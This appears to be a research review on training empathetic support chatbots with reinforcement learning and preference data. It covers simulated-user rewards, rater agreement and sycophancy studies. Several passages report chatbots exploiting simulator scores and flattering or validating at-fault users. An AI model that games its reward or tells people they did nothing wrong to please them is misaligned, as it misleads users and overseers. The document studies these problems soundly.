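| "What are you most afraid your parents will say?" | Uncomfortable, but answers: "That they were right about nursing." | −2 | 38 |
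| "Have you been carrying that since the first exam?" | Feels understood: "I never asked for help. It would have proved them right." | +8 | 46 |
| "So asking for help began to feel like failing. Does it still?" | Sees the past year differently | +10 | 56 |

In another conversation with the same student, the chatbot opens with "You're brilliant, and that exam was obviously unfair." The score rises to 45, then to 46 after more praise, and drops to 42 when the student notices the chatbot is repeating itself. Comparing the two conversations after the first reply would rank flattery above questions, by 45 to 38, even though the questions earn a higher final reward, 0.56 compared with 0.42.

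GRPO, one of the two algorithms that Wang, Ma and colleagues used, compares several conversations with the same user. If two more end at 0.50 and 0.32, the four advantages are 1.22, −0.33, 0.56 and −1.44. Every word the chatbot wrote in the first conversation gets the advantage of 1.22, even if one of its replies was poor. The early question now gets credit for its later benefit, but it takes many conversations to separate the replies that helped from those that merely appeared in good conversations. PPO, the other algorithm, can assign credit more precisely if its value model learns to predict the final score partway through a conversation.

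### From 13.3 to 79.2

Wang, Ma and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, with both algorithms. In two of the four runs, the chatbot got no reward unless it wrote out its reasoning before each reply.

| Version | SAGE score | Conversations ending below 10 | Maths | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 13.3 | 76% | 77.8 | 26.7 |
| PPO, with reasoning | 79.2 | 9% | 76.6 | 28.0 |
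| PPO, no reasoning | 61.7 | 23% | 76.2 | 33.3 |
| GRPO, with reasoning | 72.0 | 10% | 75.2 | 29.3 |
| GRPO, no reasoning | 68.3 | 10% | 77.4 | 30.0 |

The best version came close to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which led the benchmark in June 2025 with a score of 82.4. The training did little damage to other skills, as maths scores fell by 0.4 to 2.6 points and coding scores rose slightly.

Most of the gain didn't depend on written reasoning. Without it, the model still achieved 73% of the improvement with PPO and 94% with GRPO. The remaining difference may not be due to reasoning alone, because the prompt without reasoning also included instructions to write brief, casual replies with interjections, which may suit a distressed user less well.

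### More reserved users, and a repeat of the training

A more demanding simulator should, in theory, produce a better chatbot. Wang, Ma and colleagues built one whose users said less about their feelings and responded well only to replies that addressed their hidden goal. It reacted positively to 33.1% of a set of sample replies, compared with 52.4% for the ordinary simulator. Training with it gave worse results, even when the reserved users were also the test:

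| PPO version | Trained on | Score with ordinary users | Score with reserved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| With reasoning | Ordinary users | 79.2 | 59.6 |
| With reasoning | Reserved users | 66.4 | 44.7 |
| No reasoning | Ordinary users | 61.7 | 47.7 |
| No reasoning | Reserved users | 19.8 | 25.9 |

The likely reason is that nearly every early conversation with a reserved user goes badly, so the rewards give the chatbot little to learn from.

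In *Dual-Loop Self-Evolution via Verifiable Emotion Feedback for Multi-Turn Empathetic Dialogue*, Wei, Jiang and colleagues (2026) defined 24 kinds of simulated user by combining levels of openness, emotional intensity and trust. Their program tracks p, the share of conversations with each kind of user that end well, and gives that kind a priority of 1 − 2|p − 0.5|. A kind of user with whom the chatbot succeeds half the time gets a priority of 1, and one with whom it succeeds 5% or 95% of the time gets 0.1. The program adds a bonus for kinds it has rarely tried.

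They also repeated the original RLVER training on a newer model, Qwen3-8B. Over three runs, its average SAGE score rose from 53.9 to 72.0, with final scores between 70.0 and 73.8. The gain is therefore repeatable, though much smaller than the original 66 points because Qwen3-8B started with a much higher score. Training with all 24 kinds of simulated user equally often gave only 69.4, while choosing them by success rate gave 79.2.

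Three annotators, who didn't know which system was which, rated conversations from 100 new scenarios on a scale from 0 to 4. The untrained model averaged 2.3, the RLVER version 3.0 and the version with chosen users 3.5. This is the best evidence that people also see an improvement. But the annotators were reading conversations with a simulated user, whose grateful messages at the end may have influenced their ratings. Neither the annotators nor anyone in the original RLVER experiments talked to the chatbot about their own problems.

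### Does the improvement hold outside the simulator?

In the original study, DeepSeek-V3 played the users in both training and testing. The test users had new personas and stories, but the same eight hidden goals and the same way of reacting. A chatbot could therefore do well by learning which replies get good reactions from DeepSeek-V3 in this role.

Results on other tests are much less impressive. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PERM*, ran the released RLVER model on EQ-Bench 3, where a language model judges emotional intelligence in difficult social situations. It scored 61.8 out of 100, compared with 60.1 for the untrained model. That difference is probably too small to mean anything, since Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, found that scores on this benchmark vary by about 4 points between repeats of the same training. Wei and colleagues' RLVER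 version did better on *EIBench* (2026), whose scenarios range from emotional support to dealing with an angry customer. Its score rose from −22.4 to −9.8, but it still scored −34.3 on the emotional support scenarios.

"Verifiable" also means less here than in mathematics, where a program can check whether an answer is right. Other researchers can rerun the simulator and read the reasoning behind each score, but they can't check the score against a person's feelings because the user is simulated. Wang, Ma and colleagues cite earlier work in which SAGE's scores correlated with an established questionnaire about relationships and with ratings of empathy. This supports using SAGE to compare chatbots that weren't trained on it. But a chatbot trained on the score can learn to exploit the simulator's errors, as happened with WorldPM and reply length.

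One sign of this would be more replies that please users without helping them. Praise did become much more common during training. Replies that Wang, Ma and colleagues class as deep empathy also became about eight times as frequent in the best run, while advice remained rare. They describe this as a move towards genuine empathy. But their deep empathy category includes agreeing with the user's view and telling stories about the supporter's own life, which a chatbot has to make up. They also judged each strategy's effectiveness by how much it raised the simulator's score, so that analysis isn't independent evidence.

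The main comparison has no SFT baseline either, such as the same model fine-tuned on its own successful conversations with the simulator (rejection-sampling fine-tuning). Only 2% of the untrained model's test conversations reached a score of 100, but at that rate 5,000 practice conversations would supply about 100 successful ones. Without this baseline, we can't tell how much of the 66-point rise needed reinforcement learning.

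### When some users want to hear that they were right

Zhang, Xie and colleagues tested whether RLVER's mix of hidden goals makes a chatbot too agreeable. They count 24.6% of its training users as seeking validation, which matches the 66 out of 500 who want to hear that they weren't at fault plus the 57 who want praise. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct several times with GRPO in RLVER's setup, varying only this share, from 0% to 50%.

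They then gave each version 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and other users vote on who was in the wrong. The voters had found half of the posters at fault. The untrained model told 34% of those posters that they had done nothing wrong. Training without validation-seekers left the figure at 34% to 36%. Each 10-point increase in the percentage of validation-seekers raised it by 3 to 4 points, which implies a rise of roughly 8 to 11 points at RLVER's usual share.

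The chatbot became more likely to endorse at-fault posters even when they asked it to tell them directly if they were wrong. Endorsement rose by 11 points with this request and by 13 without it. The user's first message gives only a weak clue to the hidden goal, so the chatbot couldn't easily learn to approve only of users who wanted validation, and it became more likely to approve of everyone.

The chatbot hadn't lost the ability to tell the two groups apart. Zhang, Xie and colleagues measured this with d′, a statistic from signal detection theory:

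d′ = z(share of not-at-fault posters endorsed) − z(share of at-fault posters endorsed)

Here z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. The untrained model endorsed 61% and 34% of the two groups, so its d′ was 0.28 − (−0.41), or 0.69. A chatbot that endorsed 74% and 48% would have the same d′ but would wrongly reassure 14 more of every 100 people at fault. In the experiment, d′ stayed the same or rose slightly as the share of validation-seekers grew.

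When the researchers revealed the user's goal during training, the chatbot endorsed users seeking validation at least 96% of the time, whether or not they were at fault. Common tests of sycophancy and emotional intelligence showed little sign of these changes.

The released RLVER models show a similar, smaller effect. When posters who were at fault had asked for honesty, the GRPO version endorsed them 3 to 6 percentage points more often than its base model, depending on the LLM judge. Approval doesn't reliably please simulated users either. In one of Wei and colleagues' examples, a young illustrator was angry with her partner for dismissing her work. The RLVER chatbot joined in with her hostility, and her score fell from 40 to 10. When the untrained model gave her generic advice, her score ended at 45.

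### PERM: combining three viewpoints

RLVER's reward considers only the user's viewpoint. Wang, Zheng and colleagues argue that this leaves out half of the exchange, and they built PERM's reward from three viewpoints. Two scores take the supporter's viewpoint and measure how well the chatbot understands the user in its written analysis and how well its reply expresses that understanding. A third takes the user's viewpoint and measures how supported the user would feel. The fourth takes a bystander's viewpoint and covers clarity, accuracy and freedom from repetition and flattery. GPT-4o-mini gives all four scores, and the program rescales them to between 0 and 1.

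The program combines the first three with a harmonic mean:

empathy reward = 3 / (1/understanding + 1/expression + 1/reception)

Suppose the chatbot analyses the nursing student's situation very well and replies very warmly, but ignores what the student asked for. Another reply is fairly good in every respect.

| Reply | Understanding | Expression | Reception | Ordinary average | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
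| Warm but unhelpful | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.73 | 0.43 |
| Fairly good throughout | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The first reply has the higher ordinary average, but the second has the higher harmonic mean, because a score as low as 0.2 adds 5 (1 ÷ 0.2) to the denominator and so pulls the harmonic mean down sharply. This avoids the problem with averaging GPT-4o's scores on the seven counselling principles, where high marks for warmth could outweigh a very low mark for safety. However, PERM doesn't give safety the same protection, because it has no separate safety score.

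The bystander's score works as a penalty of 0.5 × (score − 1). If the warm reply scores 0.4 because it is full of flattery, it loses 0.3 and its reward falls to 0.13.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 3,000 situations from EmpatheticDialogues and compared it with several alternatives on EQ-Bench 3.

| Version | Overall score |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 60.1 |
| SFT on human replies | 38.2 |
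| SFT on GPT-4o-mini's replies | 58.8 |
| Reinforcement learning with a general reward model | 62.3 |
| PERM | 66.6 |
| PERM without the understanding score | 62.3 |
| PERM without the bystander penalty | 64.9 |

Removing the bystander penalty made the chatbot's replies warmer but lowered the overall score, as one would expect if the penalty discourages showy empathy. The researchers removed one score at a time, so these results don't show whether the harmonic mean works better than an ordinary average.

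PERM beat both SFT versions, but neither was a strong baseline. SFT on the short human replies in EmpatheticDialogues made the model much worse, as training on short human replies had in *EmPO* and *DecoupledESC*. Neither version was trained on the model's own replies with the highest PERM scores.

Sixty-eight participants also compared PERM's replies with those of other models. On EQ-Bench scenarios, they judged PERM more empathetic than the untrained model in 68.8% of comparisons and more empathetic than the model trained with a general reward model in 66.7%. On EmpatheticDialogues, they chose PERM over the second model in 50% of comparisons, so the advantage depends on the situation. PERM trains on single replies, so a question that helps three turns later is rewarded only if GPT-4o-mini scores it highly straight away.

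### What reinforcement learning adds after SFT

Two studies each tested the same model after SFT and again after further training with reinforcement learning, which isolates the effect of the added stage. Neither study trained its model on conversations with a simulated user.

In *Empathy-R1*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B to answer long Chinese posts about personal problems. Before replying, the model writes an analysis of the person's emotions and situation, the causes and beliefs behind them, what the person wants, and how to respond. They used SFT on only 200 examples to teach it this format. They then trained it with GRPO, in which a response earned one point for the right format and one point if a reward model rated the answer as relevant enough to the post.

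The average of four automatic measures of wording fell from 0.246 to 0.232 after SFT, then rose to 0.262 after reinforcement learning. GRPO without SFT reached 0.255. Reinforcement learning more than made up for the loss after SFT, much as it did with Echo-N1, but this is a weak test of SFT because it used only 200 examples, which were meant to teach a format. After reinforcement learning, overlap with human answers rose from 0.249 to 0.314 for single words but fell by about half, from 0.092 to 0.045, for longer sequences.

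Twenty members of the public ranked the replies of six systems. They put the final model first for 44.3% of posts and the untrained model first for 16.3%. The SFT version wasn't among the six, so the ranking can't show what reinforcement learning contributed.

*Modeling Multiple Support Strategies within a Single Turn for Emotional Support Conversations* provides a clearer comparison. It trained Llama-3.1-8B to use several strategies in one message, either writing the whole message at once or adding one strategy at a time. SFT included written reasoning from four larger models. The GRPO reward then measured how closely the chatbot's sequence of strategies matched the human supporter's:

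reward = 1 − (number of edits needed / length of the longer sequence)

If the human supporter reflected a feeling, reassured and then asked a question, but the chatbot only reflected and asked, one insertion would make the chatbot's sequence match. The reward would then be 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67. The version that added one strategy at a time also earned a point for stopping when the human did.

For testing, GPT-5 played the users in 130 conversations and judged whether their distress had eased enough within ten turns.

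| Version | SFT | SFT with reasoning | SFT with reasoning, then GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole message at once | 17.7% | 32.3% | 34.6% |
| One strategy at a time | 16.2% | 26.2% | 40.0% |

Reinforcement learning added 3 successful conversations out of 130 in the first case, which could easily be chance, and 18 in the second, which probably isn't. In the first case, adding reasoning to the SFT data had helped far more, with 19 extra successes. The simulator wasn't used in training, so these gains can't come from the model learning to suit it, as RLVER's could.

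The success rate is still a doubtful measure of support. GPT-5 had no successful conversations as the supporter, although human raters in *HEART* usually preferred replies from models such as GPT-5 to those of the original ESConv supporters. Three professional annotators also preferred the trained version that had been less successful with the simulated users. They ranked 50 conversations from each of three systems, with 1 as the best rank. The version they preferred, which wrote the whole message at once, averaged 1.66 overall, compared with 2.00 for the version that added one strategy at a time.

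## How far do people agree on which reply is more supportive?

Preference training can only teach what raters can recognise, and raters of supportive replies sometimes disagree. Six clinicians who compared therapeutic replies agreed barely more often than chance would predict (kappa 0.048), while two therapists agreed on 87% of counselling pairs after researchers had removed the close ones. The studies used different raters, replies and questions, so they can't show which of these explains the disagreement.

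Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, had experts, crowdworkers and language models answer the same questions about the same 200 conversations. They took 50 from each of four datasets:

- EmpatheticDialogues, limited to conversations about negative emotions.
- The Reddit part of the EPITOME dataset.
- Perceived Empathy, in which people described a personal situation and received one written reply.
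- Lend an Ear, in which participants had four minutes to support a simulated partner with a problem at work.

Each dataset has its own questions, 21 in all. The three experts, two senior communication professors and a junior scholar, are all authors of the paper. Each gave 1,050 ratings. The datasets' original creators collected most of the crowdworkers' 2,844 ratings. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet also answered the questions, and the main results use Gemini's answers.

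### Where the LLM judge fell between experts and crowd

Kumar and colleagues used a weighted kappa, in which a two-point disagreement counts four times as much as a one-point disagreement. The table shows averages of their results for individual questions. The last two columns compare Gemini's and the crowd's ratings with the median of the three experts' ratings.

| Dataset | Expert with expert | Experts with Gemini | Experts with crowd |
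|---|---|---|---|
| EmpatheticDialogues | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| EPITOME | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Perceived Empathy | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.23 |
| Lend an Ear | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.29 |

Across the 21 questions, median agreement was 0.58 between experts, 0.60 between experts and Gemini, and 0.33 between experts and the crowd. The paper's discussion gives 0.20 for the crowd, but its detailed results support 0.33. Gemini agreed with the experts more closely than the crowd did on 18 questions. The exceptions were fluency and relevance in EmpatheticDialogues, and warmth in EPITOME.

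Randhawa and colleagues cite the experts' average kappas, which range from 0.41 on EmpatheticDialogues to 0.60 on Perceived Empathy, as evidence that moderate agreement is normal for empathy. Kumar and colleagues report these figures as averages, but they match the agreement between only two of the three experts. Averaging all three pairs raises the kappa for EPITOME from 0.46 to 0.55 and barely changes the others.

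When the study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in February 2026, Northwestern University's *Northwestern study finds LLMs are generally reliable for judging empathic communications* (2026) described the models as almost as good as experts and much better than non-experts. That summarises the numbers fairly, but the comparison favoured the models in two ways. The median of three experts' scores is steadier than any single expert's scores, so it is easier to agree with. Gemini's prompt also contained a long guide to empathic communication and three conversations that the experts had already scored, while most crowdworkers had much less guidance.

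This matters less to a developer who wants the experts' standard applied to thousands of replies. But humans wrote every reply in the study, and experts may find it harder to agree about replies from modern chatbots, which are often uniformly fluent and warm.

### Agreement about what a reply does and what it conveys

Agreement depended heavily on the question. In the table, the figure for expert with expert is the middle value of the three pairings.

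| What the question asks about the reply | Expert with expert | Experts with Gemini | Experts with crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives practical advice | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Explores the person's experience | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Shifts the focus to the supporter | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| Would make the person feel understood | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| Expresses warmth or concern | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
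| Dismisses the person's emotions | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Validates the person's emotions | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Communicates understanding | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.37 |

Experts agreed most about things they could point to in the text, such as a question or a piece of advice. It is easier to see that "What are you most afraid your parents will say?" is a question than to judge whether it shows an understanding of the nursing student's shame. Randhawa and colleagues found something similar with patients' messages. Their two annotators had a kappa of 0.52 on whether a message called for an emotional reaction, but 0.40 on whether it called for the doctor to show understanding. The lead author reviewed 50 disputed cases of implied distress and found that either label was reasonable in more than half of them.

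The crowdworkers agreed with the experts most about warmth. A reward model trained on crowd labels may therefore be most reliable at judging warmth, which is also the quality a chatbot can most easily exaggerate. But this result comes from a single dataset with one crowdworker per conversation.

Gemini did worst at judging whether a reply dismissed the user's emotions. Agreement among the experts was 0.49, but none of the three models agreed with them above 0.17 under any prompt. A developer who used one of these models to label preference pairs could reward replies that dismiss the user's feelings.

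Asking more questions about a reply can add little information. For eight of the nine Perceived Empathy questions, including whether the person would feel validated, affirmed and accepted, an expert's other answers predicted at least 90% of the variation in that answer. A reward that combines several of these scores may mostly count the same impression more than once.

### One reply, four readings

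In one Lend an Ear conversation, the supporter replied, "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts considered this dismissive because it treats the partner's trouble as something that happens to everyone. One crowdworker marked it as validating emotions, another as encouraging the partner to say more, a third as showing understanding and a fourth as dismissive.

In 48% of the conversations that the experts found dismissive, at least one crowdworker saw validation or understanding. No two experts disagreed in that way. Some conversations had as many as 11 crowdworkers, which makes one stray answer more likely, but the median was three, the same as the number of experts.

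Crowdworkers also gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the crowdworkers gave supporters credit for good intentions. In an EPITOME conversation, a supporter asked a lonely person, "Anyone in your life you could reach out to?" The crowdworker scored this as strong exploration, while the experts scored it as weak because it passed the job of support to somebody else. Gemini's score agreed with the experts', but its guide included an almost identical question as an example of what to avoid.

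Preference training needs only the order of two replies, so raters who score too generously can still be useful. In *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026) found that lay participants reliably judged replies more empathetic when they met expert criteria. Generous crowdworkers may therefore still rank clear cases correctly.

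### When assessors preferred the LLM's labels

*Labels Generated by Large Language Models Help Measure People's Empathy in Vitro* (Hasan, Yao and colleagues, 2025) examines whether LLM labels could replace doubtful crowd labels. Crowdworkers had read news stories about people in trouble, written short essays about their reactions and rated their own feelings from 1 to 7. One person wrote "my heart just breaks" but gave themselves a 1. Another summarised a mining disaster without expressing any emotion and gave themselves a 7. Llama 3, an open model from Meta, scored the first essay 6.4 and the second 1.83.

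Three assessors then chose between the LLM score and the crowd score for 20 essays without knowing which was which. A majority preferred the LLM score for 18 of them, and the vote was unanimous for 8.

Hasan and colleagues picked the 20 essays with the largest disagreements, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary cases. The assessors were co-authors of the paper. More importantly, they judged the empathy expressed in the essay, while the writers had rated what they felt. The person who wrote about the mine may have felt a great deal without showing it. None of these ratings were of supportive replies, so the study doesn't show that LLMs are better than crowdworkers at choosing between two replies to a distressed user.

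Hasan and colleagues got a better idea of how many labels were wrong by training a small model to predict the writers' self-ratings and testing it on ratings they had left unchanged. With the original training labels, the model's predictions had a correlation of 0.54 with those ratings. Replacing training labels with Llama's only where the two differed by more than four points raised the correlation to 0.59, but replacing all of them lowered it to 0.48. The labels furthest from Llama's therefore probably included mistakes, while the others contained information about the writers that Llama could not get from the text.

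### Random mistakes and shared bias

Suppose everyone would prefer the question about the nursing student's parents to "Maybe nursing isn't for you", but 30% of the labels flip at random because raters misread a reply or click the wrong button. The question is then labelled as better only 70% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the score gap that best fits these labels is log(0.7 / 0.3), about 0.85. With perfect labels, training could widen the gap indefinitely.

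If a share p of raters really prefer the question, its share of the labels is 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p), with these results:

| Raters who prefer the question | Labels for the question | Score gap without errors | Score gap with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 54% | 0.41 | 0.16 |
| 90% | 66% | 2.20 | 0.66 |
| 100% | 70% | Unlimited | 0.85 |

The gaps shrink, but the question stays ahead in every row. Random errors change the order only if they affect more than half of the labels, but they do make training less efficient. In a close case like the first row, developers need about six times as many labels to be equally sure which reply is ahead.

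More labels don't correct a bias that raters share, and they can make the wrong answer look more certain. Suppose a reply that asks a question deserves a score 0.5 higher than a long, gushing reply, so 62% of unbiased raters would choose it. If a general liking for length and warmth adds 1.0 to the gushing reply's score, the question falls 0.5 behind and only 38% of raters choose it. The gushing reply would then win a majority vote about 80% of the time with 11 raters and 99% with 101.

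People or LLM judges may agree closely because they share a bias. In Hasan and colleagues' study, agreement between Llama and GPT-4o was 0.80 on a scale similar to kappa, compared with 0.27 between Llama and the essay writers. Both models may have read the essays correctly, but they could also share biases from similar training data.

### Clinicians judging ChatGPT's replies

The largest clinical comparison comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published that October. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies to users in serious situations and judged whether each was desirable. Compared with GPT-4o, an updated GPT-5 gave fewer undesirable replies in all three areas:

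| Area | Replies reviewed | Reduction in undesirable replies |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 677 | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 630 | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 507 | 42% |

The clinicians agreed on whether a reply was undesirable 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI doesn't report kappa, which would depend on how many replies the clinicians considered undesirable. If they considered half the replies undesirable, kappa would be between 0.42 and 0.54. If they considered only a fifth undesirable, chance agreement would be 68% and kappa would be between 0.09 and 0.28.

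If all the disagreement came from independent random mistakes, each clinician would be mislabelling 13% to 18% of replies. These mistakes would make GPT-5's improvement look smaller than it was, because they add false alarms to both models' totals. For example, if 15% of labels were wrong, a real fall in undesirable replies from 40% to 20% would look like a fall from 43% to 29%. The measured reduction would be 33% instead of 50%. Random disagreement therefore isn't a good reason to doubt that GPT-5 improved.

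Shared bias is a bigger concern, because the clinicians who rated the models came from a group of more than 170 that also wrote ideal replies and advised OpenAI on its approach. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect how well GPT-5 learned this group's standard. That standard could be a good one for a crisis, but users or other clinicians might not share it.

### Do raters have a preference to report?

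All of this assumes that each rater has a preference, even if the label sometimes records it wrongly. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that often there is no such preference. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions on which they have no opinion, and that their answers can change with the wording. Ghafouri and colleagues sort raters' responses into four types:

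- **Non-attitudes.** The rater has no view but has to answer. One person rated the same exchange of "Hello" and "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions.
- **Constructed preferences.** The rater forms a view on the spot, based on whatever stands out at that moment.
- **Measurement artefacts.** The rater misunderstands the task or doesn't read the reply properly.
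- **Genuine preferences.** The rater has a real view, which should stay fairly stable when the question comes up again in different words.

The researchers looked for inconsistent ratings in two datasets. PRISM contains people's ratings of chatbot replies, and PluriHarms contains ratings of how harmful it would be to answer various requests. In PRISM, they found 136 pairs in which the same person gave ratings at least 15 points apart for replies to similar prompts. The replies were the same in only 65 of those pairs, so in the rest the person may have liked one reply better. In 44 of the 65, the replies also came from the same model. The researchers judged 25 of these 44 to be non-attitudes and 14 to be constructed preferences. They examined only inconsistent ratings, so these numbers don't show how common either type is overall.

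For PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues calculated an inconsistency ratio for each rater and harm theme:

inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / average variance of random groups of that rater's scores

If the variance of someone's scores on one theme is 400, and the average variance of random groups of their scores is 800, the ratio is 0.5. A ratio near 1 means that knowing the theme doesn't help predict how the person will rate a request. Most raters had an average ratio below 1, so their answers weren't random.

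Ghafouri and colleagues report that the more consistent half of raters gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than the less consistent half. Removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests. They argue that ordinary models of random error can't account for this, because the inconsistency shifts verdicts in one direction.

The evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion, because a high ratio can also mean that a rater is paying attention. Requests about self-harm range from sincere questions about risk to requests for methods, and a careful rater will score them very differently. Someone who gives every such request a 90 looks more consistent and also has a higher average, which could explain part of the 13-point difference. Removing any half of the raters would also flip some close verdicts. The paper's appendix reports 17 flipped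 requests with only the more consistent raters and 11 with only the less consistent ones. The 18.6% shows that the choice of raters affects the verdicts, but not which raters were right.

None of these experiments tested which reply a distressed person would find more supportive. Ghafouri and colleagues mention emotional support only as an example of a judgement on which people may lack stable preferences. The closest test asked 98 raters how harmful it would be to answer each of two requests for information about self-injury, one of which said that the user wanted to avoid the risks. Of these raters, 11.2% scored this safer request as more harmful than the other by more than 15 points.

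An important part of their argument still applies to emotional support. They point out that "helpful" can mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. In the nursing student's case, a rater who thinks support means listening will always choose the question, while one who thinks it means solving the problem will always choose the study plan. Because each rater is consistent, repeating the comparison won't reveal that they are using different definitions of support. Developers would need to ask raters for their reasons or define the criterion more clearly.

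Showing raters some comparisons twice can at least reveal those who have no stable preference. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of the items for each rater, with at least 20 other items in between. Repeating 5% of 10,000 ratings at 50 cents each would add only $250 to a $5,000 budget.

### Observers and the people who receive the reply

Observers who agree with one another may still misjudge how a reply feels to the person who receives it. In the Perceived Empathy data, people rated the replies to their own stories. On the six questions that both recipients and observers answered, the crowd's median kappa with the recipients was 0.33 and the experts' was 0.11.

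Kumar and colleagues suggest that crowdworkers agree with recipients more than experts do because crowdworkers and recipients both tend to give high ratings out of politeness. Recipients mostly used scores from 5 to 7 on the seven-point scale. The closer agreement therefore may not mean that crowdworkers understand recipients better.

Weighted kappa is sensitive to such differences in level. Suppose recipients rate three replies 5, 6 and 7, and an expert rates them 3, 4 and 5. They agree completely about the order, but the weighted kappa is only 0.25. The experts' 0.11 therefore doesn't prove that they would prefer different replies than the recipients did. A rank correlation would be more informative for preference training.

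Each recipient in this dataset also saw only one reply. Two people who react the same way may give different ratings, such as 5 and 7, and no observer could predict that difference from the text. To learn which reply recipients prefer, researchers would have to show the same person two replies to their own message. ESConv's helpfulness ratings avoid part of this problem because each help-seeker rated several messages, but those messages came at different points in the conversation.

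Randhawa and colleagues chose annotators without clinical training partly because patients and clinicians often disagree about how empathetic a clinician has been, and they wanted judgements closer to the patient's experience. That is reasonable for judging warmth, but the annotators sometimes failed to recognise serious conditions, such as complications after a liver transplant. Developers may therefore need recipients or lay raters to judge how a reply feels, and clinicians to judge whether it misses something important.

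### When people know that an AI wrote the reply

Raters often compare replies without knowing who wrote them, while most users know they are talking to a chatbot. The Perceived Empathy conversations come from a 2024 study of this difference by Yin, Jia and Wakslak. Paid online workers answered some of the participants' stories, and Microsoft's Bing Chat answered others. According to Kumar and colleagues, participants often preferred the AI's replies. But Yin, Jia and Wakslak found that labelling a reply as AI-written made people feel less heard.

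Ratings without a label may therefore overestimate how much comfort a chatbot will give. This wouldn't necessarily harm preference training, because if the label lowers every reply's score by the same amount, the gap between two chatbot replies stays the same and so does the preferred reply.

The label could change the order if it affects some replies more than others. "I failed my driving test and hid it for weeks" may comfort the nursing student if it seems to come from a person, but it is obviously untrue from a chatbot. Suppose this reply scores 0.4 above the question about the student's parents when neither has a label. If the label lowers the driving-test reply's score by 1.0 and the question's by only 0.2, the question ends up 0.4 ahead. The label might also lower scores for expressions of shared feeling, such as "I feel really sad for you". Randhawa and colleagues warn that users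 may find automated warmth hollow or manipulative. Developers could test this by asking people to compare the same pairs of replies with and without the label.

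## Do people prefer the replies that are good for them?

Raters can only report which reply they like, even if they agree perfectly and never misread one. Suppose the nursing student admits, "I told my parents I passed the first time." One reply is, "You were protecting yourself, and they'd only have made it worse. You did nothing wrong." Another is, "You must have been dreading their reaction. What would it be like if they heard it from someone else?" The student may prefer the first reply every time, and a reward model could learn that preference without error, but the preference doesn't show whether the first reply leaves the student better off a month later.

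Still, there are good reasons to trust the student. Feeling understood is part of being helped, and the student knows things that an expert reading the message doesn't, such as how the parents behave when they are angry. Hiding a failed exam from a violent parent may be sensible, so an expert who insists on honesty could be imposing a value rather than correcting a mistake.

Both replies acknowledge the student's feelings, but only the first approves of the lie. Much of the disagreement about whether people prefer replies that are bad for them comes from studies that don't distinguish acknowledging someone's feelings from approving of their actions.

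### How strongly preference data favours validation

*ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured social sycophancy, defined as protecting a user's self-image too much. An LLM judge marked whether each reply validated the user's feelings or perspective, gave only indirect guidance, or accepted the user's framing of the problem. On general requests for advice, 11 language models validated the user in 72% of replies on average, compared with 22% for human replies. The models accepted the user's framing in 88% of replies, compared with 60% for humans.

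Another test used Reddit posts about conflicts in which readers had sided with the poster. GPT-4o retold each story from the other person's side. On average, the models told both people they were not in the wrong in 48% of the conflicts, so they weren't just applying more lenient moral standards than Reddit.

The researchers looked for a cause by applying the same judge to pairs of replies from existing preference datasets. The first two columns of figures cover 1,445 requests for advice from three datasets. The last two cover 10,000 random pairs from HH-RLHF, a dataset for training helpful and harmless assistants.

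| Feature of the reply | Advice, preferred | Advice, rejected | HH-RLHF, preferred | HH-RLHF, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validates the user | 38% | 33% | 5% | 4% |
| Gives indirect guidance | 58% | 54% | 47% | 41% |
| Accepts the user's framing | 18% | 19% | 55% | 55% |

The differences in validation and indirectness are statistically significant but small, though training can in principle magnify them. Assuming that validation in one reply is independent of validation in the other, raters chose the validating reply in about 55% of the advice pairs where only one reply validated the user. Under Bradley–Terry, that is a score gap of 0.22. The ideal chatbot in the DPO derivation multiplies the odds of a validating reply by exp(0.22/β), or about 9 if β is 0.1. If nothing else distinguished the replies, a chatbot that validated users a third of the time before training would do so about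 82% of the time afterwards. Real training rarely gets that far, and other differences between replies also matter.

Whether more validation is a fault depends on what it validates. The *ELEPHANT* judge flags any acknowledgement of feelings, so it would probably flag both replies to the nursing student. *FIGS* (2026), a benchmark designed to measure sycophancy without penalising empathy, criticises *ELEPHANT* for this. In one experiment, GPT-5.6-Luna wrote cold replies intended to minimise all three *ELEPHANT* scores. The replies passed *ELEPHANT*, but most failed the *FIGS* check for well-judged validation. In another comparison, the validation score flagged both replies and only the framing score distinguished them.

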